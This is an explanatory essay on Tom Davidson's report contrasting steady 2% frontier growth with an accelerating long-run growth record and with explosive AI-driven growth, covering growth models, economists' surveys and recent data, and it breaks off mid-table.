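# Tom Davidson's standard story and explosive growth story of long-run economic growth

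## Two records of growth that point to different futures

The standard story and the explosive growth story are two readings of the history of economic growth. They lead to very different forecasts for the rest of this century, and which forecast looks natural depends a great deal on how far back the data go. Tom Davidson named both stories in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. On the standard story, income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, and growth until 2100 will look broadly similar. On the explosive growth story, world output has grown faster and faster for 10,000 years, and this acceleration will carry growth past 30% a year by 2100.

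The two readings also use different measures. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, which equals population multiplied by average income. It can double because there are twice as many people or because people are twice as rich. Frontier growth is the growth of income per person in the countries with the most advanced technology, so it doesn't count population growth. Economists usually use the United States to represent these countries.

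### Why a grantmaker asked

Open Philanthropy funded work on the risks of advanced AI alongside many other causes, and how much to spend on it depended partly on how soon such AI would arrive. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a forecast of "transformative AI", which she defined only by its effect on the world, as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. She made this measurable by tying it to economic growth. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021) that it meant an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

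Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could have this effect once people ran copies of it everywhere, and then when someone could afford that much. The estimate of the computation alone spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media, because many inputs were still in flux and the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

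The dates affected how Open Philanthropy would spend its money. Cotra told Filan that she cared most about whether transformative AI had a decent chance, tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could direct it to existing institutions and techniques. If there was no plausible case for it arriving in the next 30 years, slower projects would become more appealing, such as work with high school students, since the people who would eventually build the technology might not have been born yet.

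An 80% chance of a tenfold acceleration is a startling claim, and there is an obvious way to challenge it. Economists forecast growth too, and the usual extrapolations give about 3% a year or less for the world as a whole. If economics supplied strong grounds for expecting 3% until 2100, it would rule out transformative AI this century, because transformative AI by definition brings much faster growth. Davidson set out to find whether it does supply such grounds. (His conclusion was that it does not, and that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.)

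A strong economic case for slow growth would be enough to reject Cotra's estimates, but the lack of one does little to confirm them, since they rest on separate arguments about computers and brains. The two thresholds also differ. Davidson describes transformative AI as bringing growth of 20 to 30% a year, but he sets his own threshold for explosive growth at 30%. An economy growing at 20% a year, which doubles in just under four years, would meet Cotra's definition as Davidson words it but not Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

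### The two records

The frontier record is the shorter and better of the two. US income per person has grown at about 1.8% a year since 1870, a rate that doubles income every 39 years. Davidson often rounds this to 2%, which would double it every 35 years. Between 1870 and 2016, US income per person rose about fourteenfold. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, it follows a nearly straight line, with the Great Depression as the only real exception. Davidson concedes that England and Western Europe fit a straight line less well.

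Economists focus on the frontier because poorer countries can grow by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. This catch-up growth can be very fast, but it slows as those countries approach the frontier. World growth is roughly the sum of frontier growth, catch-up growth and population growth, so the world economy can grow at 3% while the frontier grows at 2%.

For the long record, Davidson used a series that his colleague David Roodman assembled from earlier scholars' estimates in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). It begins in 10,000 BCE with world output of $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars. That is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year each, the amount the economic historian Angus Maddison took as the price of bare subsistence. Nobody measured output in the Neolithic, but most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so a rough population count gives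 a rough figure for output. For some ancient societies, including China and Rome, these counts can draw on censuses. By 2019, annual output had reached about $74 trillion.

That is about fifteen and a half doublings in 12,000 years, or one every 775 years on average. The most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

Davidson picks out the dates at which growth in this series first passed three levels, each ten times the one before. The formula for turning a yearly growth rate *g* into a doubling time is ln(2) / ln(1 + *g*), which gives:

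| Yearly growth of GWP | When growth first passed this level | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | around 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | around 1400 | about 230 years |
| 3% | shortly after 1900 | about 23 years |
| 30% | never so far | about 2.6 years |

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays fixed, which also keeps the doubling time fixed. In the table the rate rises over time, so the growth is super-exponential. The first tenfold increase in the rate took some 6,400 years and the second about 500, so someone naively extrapolating the trend would expect the third within decades.

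That arithmetic is only a rough guide. If the third step were shorter than the second by the same factor as the second was shorter than the first, growth would have reached 30% around 1940, which it did not. Davidson is also inconsistent about the middle date. In answering an objection, he writes of people in 1750 as living when growth had never exceeded 0.3%. The underlying data are uncertain enough to allow such discrepancies. In his shorter companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson warns that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500. It is safe to say that ancient growth was far slower than modern growth, but much less certain that growth climbed smoothly from one level to the other, and a good part of the case for the explosive growth story depends on that smooth climb.

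The starting date also affects whether growth at the frontier appears to accelerate. Davidson saw clear acceleration in output and income per person in the United States, England and France when he used data from 1700 onward, some when he started from 1800, and almost none when he started from about 1900. The two records are therefore less contradictory than they first appear, because frontier growth also accelerated before it became roughly steady.

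### Three stories

Davidson's standard story covers any forecast in which growth up to 2100 resembles growth since about 1900. In the central version, frontier growth continues at 2%, and GWP grows slightly faster because of population growth and catch-up. Davidson also includes forecasts of a marked slowdown or of a rise to, say, 4%. Most long-range economic models and the economists who answered the survey he consulted give forecasts within this range. Signs that growth is slowing are therefore consistent with the standard story, and favor one version of it over others.

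The explosive growth story covers forecasts in which GWP growth exceeds 30% a year by 2100. Davidson illustrates this pace by imagining past technological changes happening ten times as fast. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between about 1880 and 1950, a change that would have taken seven years at the faster pace. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 around 3.5 billion people used smartphones. That change would have taken four years. He adds that such growth would not necessarily be good, since that depends on how it affects human welfare and the planet.

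Neither story, as Davidson defines them, covers growth between 4% and 30% a year. An economy growing at 10% a year would double about every seven years, a greater break with the past century than any mainstream forecaster expects.

Davidson calls his third position the ignorance story. It holds that nobody can explain why growth sped up over thousands of years, or why it then held steady at the frontier, well enough to be confident about what comes next. Someone who takes this view gives some weight to each of the other two stories and some to paths that fit neither. The ignorance story is mainly an argument against certainty rather than a forecast, since ruling out another acceleration requires knowing something about what caused the earlier ones.

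Based on the raw data alone, Davidson came close to this third position, neither ruling out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expecting it. He gave more weight to the standard story for the near future, because its data are recent and of higher quality, and increasing weight to the explosive growth story for more distant dates, because it draws on a longer series. His reason for relying on recent data in the near term is hard to dispute, but his reason for giving more weight to the longer series later is weaker than it sounds. A long series helps with a long forecast only if whatever drove growth in the distant past is still at work or could start up again, and the series alone can't show whether either is true.

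The contrast still appears in work published since the report. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a paper from February 2026, starts its scenarios from a historical trend of 2.07% a year, and in the most dramatic one growth jumps to 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) contrasts a reasonable expectation of 2.5% a year or less, based on slowing population growth and the end of catch-up, with the pattern of the past 12,000 years. He also remarks that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth. This is surprising, because the economy has grown at a steady rate for more than a century, but a few basic ideas about how economies grow explain it.

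### How growth can feed on itself

In a growth model, output comes from a combination of inputs, usually labor (workers), capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and technology (broadly, everything people know about how to produce things). An input is exogenous if the modeler takes its future path from outside the model, for instance by using United Nations population projections, and endogenous if the model includes an account of what makes it grow.

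Capital is nearly always endogenous. People consume most of what they produce and invest the rest, so each year the capital stock gains a share of output and loses whatever wears out. More output leads to more investment, which adds capital and raises output again. Economists call an input like this accumulable, meaning that a rise in output makes it grow faster.

By itself, this loop weakens over time because capital has diminishing returns. Davidson asks the reader to imagine giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them, then another billion, and so on. The first billion would raise output a lot. After ten billion, the next billion would make little difference because hardly anyone would be left to use them.

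A toy economy shows what changes when other inputs grow as well. It has 100 workshops, each with one worker and one machine, and each workshop makes 10 units of goods a year, for a total of 1,000. The economy invests a fifth of its output in new machines, which cost 100 units apiece and never wear out. It therefore adds 2 machines in the first year, and its capital grows by 2%. Suppose that output is proportional to technology, to machines raised to the power 0.4 and to workers raised to the power 0.6. (The 0.4 matches the share of income that Davidson assigns to capital.) Then:

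| What has doubled | Machines | Output | New machines next year | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 2% |
| Machines | 200 | 1,320 | 2.6 | 1.3% |
| Machines and workers | 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 2% |
| Machines, workers and technology | 200 | 4,000 | 8 | 4% |

If the machines double but the workforce doesn't, output rises by only a third, so investment doesn't keep up with the capital stock and growth slows. If both double, the economy is two copies of the original, so output doubles and growth holds steady. If each workshop also becomes twice as productive, output quadruples and the growth rate doubles. This last case is an example of increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

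This is possible because any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property that the economist Paul Romer put at the center of growth theory in 1990. Two factories can't use the same machine or worker at the same time, but they can both use the same design for a solar panel. So when the toy economy goes from 100 workshops to 200, it needs another 100 workers and 100 machines, but all 200 workshops can use the existing knowledge at no extra cost. Any improvement in that knowledge raises output further.

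If *X* is the quantity of all the accumulable inputs, growing in step, and the yearly addition to *X* is proportional to *X* raised to some power *r*, then growth is slower than exponential when *r* is below 1, exponential when *r* equals 1, and faster than exponential when *r* is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses this notation for the capability of AI systems, and the algebra is the same. In the toy economy, *r* is 0.4 when only machines accumulate, 1 when machines and workers do, and 2 when technology grows in step with both.

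This also explains Roodman's remark, since growth stays steady only if *r* is exactly 1. Any other value eventually makes growth slow down or accelerate.

The bottom row of the table assumes that technology doubles along with everything else. But if each improvement takes more research to find than the last, technology can fall behind the other inputs unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Much therefore depends on whether labor is accumulable, meaning that a richer economy produces more people. This seems to have been true for most of history, but it stopped in the rich countries around 1880, when higher incomes began to go with smaller families.

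## The case for the standard story

After birth rates in the rich countries began to fall, growth at the frontier settled near 2% a year. Economists who forecast output to 2100 work almost entirely with data from after that change. Davidson found that they use statistical extrapolation, growth models and surveys of experts.

### Three ways to forecast a century

Statistical extrapolation treats growth in any year as a fixed long-run average plus a disturbance that may persist but eventually cancels out. The forecaster estimates both from income per person since 1900 and projects growth forward. In the two applications that Davidson studied, average growth to 2100 was about 2%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. That puts 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. The implied odds are this low because the forecaster assumed a fixed average, so they don't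 settle whether explosive growth will happen. Under that assumption, explosive growth is possible only if the true average was huge all along and a century of negative disturbances hid it.

The growth models behind these forecasts usually treat labor and technology as exogenous, and assume that technology keeps improving at its average rate since 1900. More elaborate versions model each country separately and let the poorer ones catch up. The models usually predict that income per person will grow by 1 to 3% a year. Davidson's impression is that economists respect this method most, because it can incorporate so much data and theory. But it is circular to use these models to judge whether growth will accelerate, because their long-run growth in income per person equals the rate of technological growth that the modeler chose at the start.

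Experts can allow for a break in the trend when they forecast growth. In 2018 Peter Christensen and colleagues surveyed economists nominated by their peers, asking each for a median and several other percentiles of average growth in world income per person until 2100. The combined answers fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 points. No expert's 90th percentile was above 6%. Davidson considers these forecasts the standard story's most compelling evidence against explosive growth.

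Davidson has reservations about the experts' forecasts. Christensen's team showed them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and first asked them about recent US growth, but told them nothing about the longer-run acceleration of growth or about AI. On average, the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specializing in it. People also tend to give ranges that are much too narrow when the question is this uncertain.

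The survey has a further weakness that Davidson doesn't mention. It asked about average growth over the whole period, and an average can hide a late change. Seventy-five years at 2% followed by five years at 30% average out at 3.6% a year, barely above the combined distribution's 90th percentile of 3.5%. An economist could therefore have given an explosion in the late 2090s more than a 10% chance and still stayed under 6%. Probably few had this in mind, but the survey is still much stronger evidence against an explosion by 2060 than against one just before 2100.

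### Why slower population growth should slow income growth

Past growth of 2% is a reasonable basis for projecting 2%, but the argument is stronger if it explains why growth has been 2%. The explanation Davidson found most convincing is the semi-endogenous growth model, which Chad Jones set out in 1995. In this model, research produces technology, and a growing population supplies the researchers. Davidson thinks it is about 75% likely that population growth is ultimately why modern incomes have grown steadily.

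Call the level of technology *A* and the amount of research effort *R*, which is roughly the number of researchers. The yearly addition to technology is then

δ × *R*^λ × *A*^φ

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ gives the returns to scale in research. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The research-returns parameter φ captures how existing technology affects the next discovery. Earlier inventions such as the internet make researchers more productive, which pushes φ up. But people tend to make the easy discoveries first, which pushes it down.

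Dividing the yearly addition by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, δ*R*^λ / *A*^(1−φ). This rate holds steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. So if research effort grows at rate *n* and technology at rate *g*, then λ*n* must equal (1 − φ)*g*, which means that

*g* = λ*n* / (1 − φ).

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated from 80 years of US data that φ is about −2.1. That makes 1 − φ equal to 3.1, so each time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes more than eight times as much research. The table uses λ = 1. Its last column is technology growth divided by 0.6, which accounts for the extra capital that better technology brings when the capital exponent is 0.4, as in the toy economy.

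| Growth of research effort | Growth of technology | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 2% a year | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 1% a year | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The top row comes close to the modern record. Research effort grew faster than population because a rising share of people went into research and more countries reached the frontier. John Fernald and Chad Jones attributed 58% of growth since 1950 to the rising share of people in research and another 20% to better education. Neither can rise forever. The share of workers in research, for example, can't exceed 100%. The United Nations also expects population growth to slow a great deal over this century.

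As these sources of growth run down, the economy slowly moves toward the bottom of the table. If research effort stopped growing, technology growth of 1.3% would halve in about 25 years and fall to 0.3% after 80. In 2017, Kruse-Andersen used a semi-endogenous model to project growth in income per person to 2100 and got an average of 0.45% a year, even without allowing for slower population growth. Davidson therefore expects growth to slow if advanced AI doesn't arrive. This is a problem for anyone persuaded of the standard story by the straight line of past growth, because the best explanation of that line implies that it will bend downward.

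How far it bends depends on φ, which is uncertain. Some economists have estimated values above 0 for the economy as a whole. Bloom's team found a value of 0.8 for computer hardware, which means that each doubling of performance makes the next 1% improvement only about 15% harder.

### The trouble with explaining a straight line

Some theories allow growth to continue at 2% without a growing population, but only if a parameter takes one precise value, just as steady growth in the toy economy needed *r* to be exactly 1. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ must be exactly 1 for a fixed number of researchers to produce a fixed percentage gain every year. φ depends on how quickly the easy discoveries run out and how much old inventions help with new ones, and there is no reason for these two effects to cancel exactly. Davidson compares this to giving one tennis player a broken arm and the other a broken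 leg and expecting an even match. Robert Solow, a founder of growth theory, thought that expecting such luck in a related model required believing in the tooth fairy.

In 2007 Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of growth models can produce constant growth only if some exact condition holds. The semi-endogenous model requires research effort to grow at a constant percentage rate, but this was roughly true in the twentieth century, and a small departure from it changes growth only a little.

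Pietro Peretto proposed a different solution in *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020). Firms in this model improve their own technology with increasing returns, which would make growth explode if the number of firms were fixed. But starting new firms is also profitable, and as their number grows, research spending is spread over more of them, so each improves more slowly. Market incentives lead new firms to appear at just the rate that keeps growth constant, which would otherwise require a lucky coincidence.

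Davidson admired Peretto's attempt but doubted that it succeeds. For the model to be right, the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, yet a few large companies dominate many industries. The model also implies that a government could send output to infinity by banning new firms. And it may only replace one coincidence with another. Peretto assumes that a firm's fixed costs rise in proportion to its technology, and confirmed to Davidson that growth would not stay constant if they rose with technology to the power 0.9.

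Davidson still gives about a 25% chance to frontier growth staying near 2% until 2100 even if population growth slows, partly because an undiscovered mechanism may stabilize growth. That seems fair, since a trend can continue whether or not anyone can explain it, and this one has lasted through two world wars and a depression. But without an explanation, it is hard to treat 2% as the rate to which growth naturally returns, which makes both a slowdown and an acceleration easier to believe.

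### AI as one more general-purpose technology

Electricity and computers both spread through the American economy while income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. On the standard story, AI will be similar. It could change many jobs and products but only sustain growth at its usual rate or raise it modestly.

The semi-endogenous model shows how this could happen even with a very good research tool. If AI made every researcher twice as productive, once and for all, technology growth would jump and then drift back as discoveries became harder, leaving technology about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to keep making researchers more productive. If it did so by 3% a year while human research effort grew by 1%, technology would grow at about 1.3%, as in the top row of the table. The growth statistics would then look the same as before,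 even though AI was contributing a great deal.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and thinks that automating intelligence could well make growth accelerate. But Jones argues that the large gains will take time, because output depends on weak links, the tasks that machines can't yet do. Jones points out that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive. This argument supports the standard story much more strongly for the next few decades than for the whole century.

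*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent survey of economists, addresses one of Davidson's complaints about the 2018 survey by asking about AI directly. The median economist expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year, above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The survey also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and their median forecast for growth in it was 3.5% a year by 2050. Their 80% range for that year was 1.0% to 7.0%, according to the team's own summary, published by the Forecasting Research Institute.

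Even when economists consider very capable AI, most don't forecast anything close to explosive growth. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economy in 2050 came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. The economists mentioned aging populations, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that passed before electrification and personal computers raised productivity. Those delays are a good reason to expect little effect by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect only 3.5% growth in 2050, twenty years after machines have overtaken people at most tasks.

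Calculations of AI's effect over the next decade or so also give modest numbers. According to the review by Karger and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both estimates use the same formula with different inputs. Acemoglu thinks most of the tasks AI can currently affect are either low-value or too hard to automate reliably. Aghion and Bunel add that even their larger gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. The explosive growth story assumes that it will, so these calculations leave out the step the two stories disagree about most.

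More recent opinion is somewhat more optimistic. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (September 2026) called growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggested 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is at or just above the top of what Davidson had in mind for the standard story. They wrote that an explosion in AI's capabilities was already happening, and they declined to argue about 2080 or 2100. The newest survey is an October *Financial Times* poll of 94 economists, described by 冷眸 (2026) in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* on the Chinese site Huxiu. In the poll, 54% expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years, though "significant" could mean half a percentage point a year or several.

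### Looking for signs of acceleration

If explosive growth were close, some evidence of it should already be visible. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) identified the signs to expect if information technology were the cause. For example, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital's share of income should be climbing toward 100% as machines replace workers. Nordhaus ran seven such tests on US data, and five were negative. In the other two, the economy was moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that extrapolation put the acceleration at around 2100 at the earliest. However, the data ended in 2014 and covered information technology as a whole, of which machine learning was then a tiny part.

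Figures for the past two years haven't clearly changed the result. US output grew by 2.4% in 2025, according to the forecasting team's survey announcement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis reported growth at an annual rate of 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth varies too much for this to be good evidence of a surge. In 2025, it rose from 0.1% in the first quarter to 4% in the second and was down to 0.2% by the fourth, as Brown (2026) noted in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

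U.S. GDP growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which covered the bureau's first estimate for the same quarter. That estimate was 3.4%, and it was revised by 0.9 points within a month, more than most economists expect AI to add in a year. AI investment contributed a lot to the quarter's growth, but much of it was spent on imported equipment, which doesn't count as American output.

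Productivity growth has also picked up, which matters more for Nordhaus's tests. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the improvement probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, and that AI's own effect has been small so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percent a year.

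By contrast, Carollo and colleagues describe the companies that produce AI models as growing extremely fast and already making up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Spending on data centers and their chips has risen steeply enough to push up memory prices. In December, Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' planned increase in investment at $500 billion over 2026 levels.

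This weakens an objection that Davidson took seriously in 2021, that no part of the economy was growing at anything like 30% a year, because one part now is. But small industries often grow very fast for a while without affecting the total, so the objection has to be about sectors that could come to make up most of the economy, as manufacturing did in the industrial revolution. Suppose AI accounted for 1% of output and doubled every year while everything else grew by 2%. In the first year, AI would add only about one percentage point to overall growth. After six years, it would be more than a third of the economy, and total output would be growing by over 30% a year.

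AI may not be able to keep doubling for that long. Much of the spending on chips and data centers is a bet on future demand, and the macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession. An industry can also shrink as a share of the economy because it becomes so productive. Farming's share shrank this way once people had plenty of food and spent their extra income on other things.

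Davidson took Nordhaus's results as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come before 2040, but they hardly changed his view of 2050 to 2100. The new figures fit that judgment, because new technologies can take decades to show up in national statistics. An economy heading for explosive growth in the 2070s could easily have the productivity growth the United States has now.

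## The case for the explosive growth story

The case for explosive growth rests on the long-run record of world output, because the past century gives little reason to expect an explosion. The argument combines a curve that fits the long-run record surprisingly well with a theory of why growth sped up.

### A curve that runs to infinity

Roodman plotted GWP since 10,000 BCE, spacing the years so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 were equally far apart. With output on a logarithmic scale as well, the data lie close to a straight line, and even the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. The line is a power law, in which output is proportional to 1 / (2047 − year)^1.8. Each time the number of years left until 2047 falls by a factor of ten, output rises about sixtyfold. On this line, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at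 the start of 2046, and infinity in 2047.

A simple rule for growth produces this curve. If *Y* is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, the yearly growth rate is roughly

*s* × *Y*^*B*

and the best fit has *s* = 0.00015 and *B* = 0.55. Because *B* is positive, a bigger economy grows faster. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. For 2019, when output was about $74 trillion, the rule gives growth of 7% a year. The next doubling would then take about 8 years, the one after it 5.5 and the one after that 3.8. Infinitely many doublings that shrink at this pace fit into about 25 years, which is how the curve can reach infinity on a particular date.

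History is much bumpier than this, so Roodman added random shocks, using the kind of mathematics used to price stock options. He hoped this would make infinite output a possibility instead of a certainty, but starting from 2019, the model still gave only a 1 in 10^69 chance of never reaching it. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Davidson gives the model's median for the first year of growth above 30% as 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

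The odds of 1 in 10^69 from Roodman's model are no more reliable than the 25 standard deviations from the standard story's statistical forecasts. The model assumes that the rule by which growth accelerates never changes, just as those forecasts assume that average growth never changes.

Infinite output is also impossible, and a similar forecast has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

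Davidson replies that a model can be accurate within limits and fail outside them, as Newton's mechanics does for objects close to the speed of light. Roodman adds that inventions take time to spread, which his equation ignores. Such delays would keep output finite but could still leave it enormous. The forecast only needs the rule to hold until growth reaches 30%. On the fitted curve, growth reaches that rate when the world economy is a little over ten times its 2019 size, and the economy has already grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE. Physical limits seem unlikely to stop it so soon. But von Foerster's curve failed because people started having fewer children, not because of physical limits, and lower fertility affects output too.

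### More people, more ideas

The theory behind the curve predates it and comes from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), which builds it from two assumptions. One is that technology limits population. When people find a better way to grow food, they can raise more children, and the population grows until income per person is back where it started. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, call this the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory. It fits the broad facts, since the estimates Kremer used have world population rising from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 425 million in 1500, while income per person rose very little.

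He also assumes that a larger population has more ideas, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use the result. Together, the two assumptions make a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas.

In the model, output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and a fixed amount of land:

*Y* = *A* × *p*^α × land^(1−α)

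The exponent 1−α is land's share of output. Dividing output by *p* shows that income per person is proportional to *A* / *p*^(1−α). If income always returns to the same level, *p*^(1−α) must grow in proportion to *A*, so population is proportional to *A*^(1/(1−α)). With a land share of one third, for example, doubling technology lets the world support eight (2³) times as many people.

Research works as it does in the semi-endogenous model, with the whole population supplying the research effort, so technology grows at the rate δ*p*^λ / *A*^(1−φ). Replacing *p* with its value in terms of *A* makes this growth rate proportional to *A* raised to the power λ/(1−α) − (1−φ). Growth therefore accelerates if

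λ/(1−α) > 1−φ.

The left side measures how much extra research the larger population does after technology improves, and the right side measures how much harder the next percentage gain has become. With λ = 1 and the estimate of −2.1 for φ, each gain becomes about 8.6 times as hard when technology doubles. If land's share is one third, the population becomes eight times as large, so growth slows very slightly. If land's share is one quarter, the population becomes sixteen times as large and growth nearly doubles. Growth accelerates only if land's share is below a threshold just under one third, so α must exceed about 2/3.

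Kremer considered one third a generous estimate of land's share. Landlords usually took less than half the crop from sharecroppers, and even very poor economies did more than farm. The condition therefore probably held, though not by a wide margin if ideas were always as hard to find as in twentieth-century America. Ideas may have been easier to find in earlier periods. When Kremer chose parameters to match both ancient population growth and modern technological growth, he got a φ of 0.4, which easily satisfies the condition.

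His simplest version, in which φ and λ are both 1, predicts that population grows at a rate proportional to its size. Across 37 periods going back to 1 million BCE, each extra billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. Nearly all of that variation comes from the last few centuries, so the fit, though impressive, hardly tests whether growth was already accelerating in ancient times.

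A better test would compare societies that don't share ideas, which rules out modern countries. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology from everywhere. Kremer therefore compared five regions that were cut off from each other about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. All five began with hunter-gatherers. By 1500 their technology differed enormously, and ranking the regions by technology gave exactly the same order as ranking them by initial population.

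Five regions would line up like this by luck once in 120 times. But Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which may be enough to explain why farming started in Eurasia first. This is hard to rule out, because Kremer inferred the initial populations from land area, and a larger landmass probably also has more useful species. The comparison supports Kremer's theory, but five cases are too few to tell whether people or species made the difference.

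### Why the acceleration stopped

The explosive growth story implies that the loop should have kept going after 1900, but at the frontier it didn't. Roodman's model gave a median prediction of about 7% for world growth in 2020, more than twice the usual rate. Each observation of world output since 1990 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier data, which is low but not low enough to reject the model. The frontier is a bigger problem, because when Roodman fitted the model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 was below the median prediction.

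Growth has paused before. Between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, world output increased by a factor of only 1.7, and between 1200 and 1400 it didn't increase at all. Both times, faster growth followed. But Davidson estimates that the present pause at the frontier has lasted about 120 years, during which output rose ten- to fifteenfold. If growth depends on the size of the economy, an increase that large should have made growth several times faster, so it is hard to dismiss the present pause as bad luck.

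Davidson attributes the end of accelerating growth to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that began in rich countries around 1880. Extra output then made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the population, which broke the feedback loop in which more output led to more people, who in turn produced more output.

Kremer had included a demographic transition in the fuller version of his model, so the explanation isn't just an attempt to save the theory after it failed. In his model, population can only grow so fast, so technology eventually grows faster and incomes rise. If richer people have fewer children, population growth then falls. Other growth theorists reached the same result in different ways. In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, fast technological change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on educating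 each one.

Another possible explanation is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson checked this by varying φ from 0.5, which fits the long-run data, to about −2, the modern estimate. Across this range, growth in the models accelerated when output led to more people and stabilized when it didn't. This favors the demographic explanation, at least if the models are roughly right about how research works.

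However, if falling birth rates ended the acceleration, the old trend is no reason to expect it to resume, and the same models predict that growth will slow as population growth does. The explosive growth story then depends on something replacing the missing people, which for Davidson would be AI that can do their work. The story becomes a forecast of what would follow from such AI, and the long-run record is evidence about how strong the feedback loop is.

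### Starting from today's growth rate

Even someone who distrusts these theories and wants to extrapolate the raw data shouldn't start from 7% growth when the world economy is growing at about 3% a year. Roodman's model makes this mistake because it assumes the shocks in each period are independent, and so treats the slow growth since 1970 as a run of bad luck that could end at any time.

Davidson built an alternative, the growth multiplier model, that starts from the current growth rate. He divided history into periods in which GWP grew by a factor of 1.6 and calculated how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. The model projects future growth by drawing at random from these past changes. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time GWP doubled.

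The table applies this average to an economy that starts at 3%, holding growth constant during each doubling.

| Doubling | Yearly growth | Years it takes | Total years so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 23.4 | 23 |
| 2nd | 4.2% | 16.8 | 40 |
| 3rd | 5.9% | 12.1 | 52 |
| 4th | 8.2% | 8.8 | 61 |
| 5th | 11.5% | 6.4 | 68 |
| 6th | 16.1% | 4.6 | 72 |
| 7th | 22.6% | 3.4 | 76 |
| 8th | 31.6% | | |

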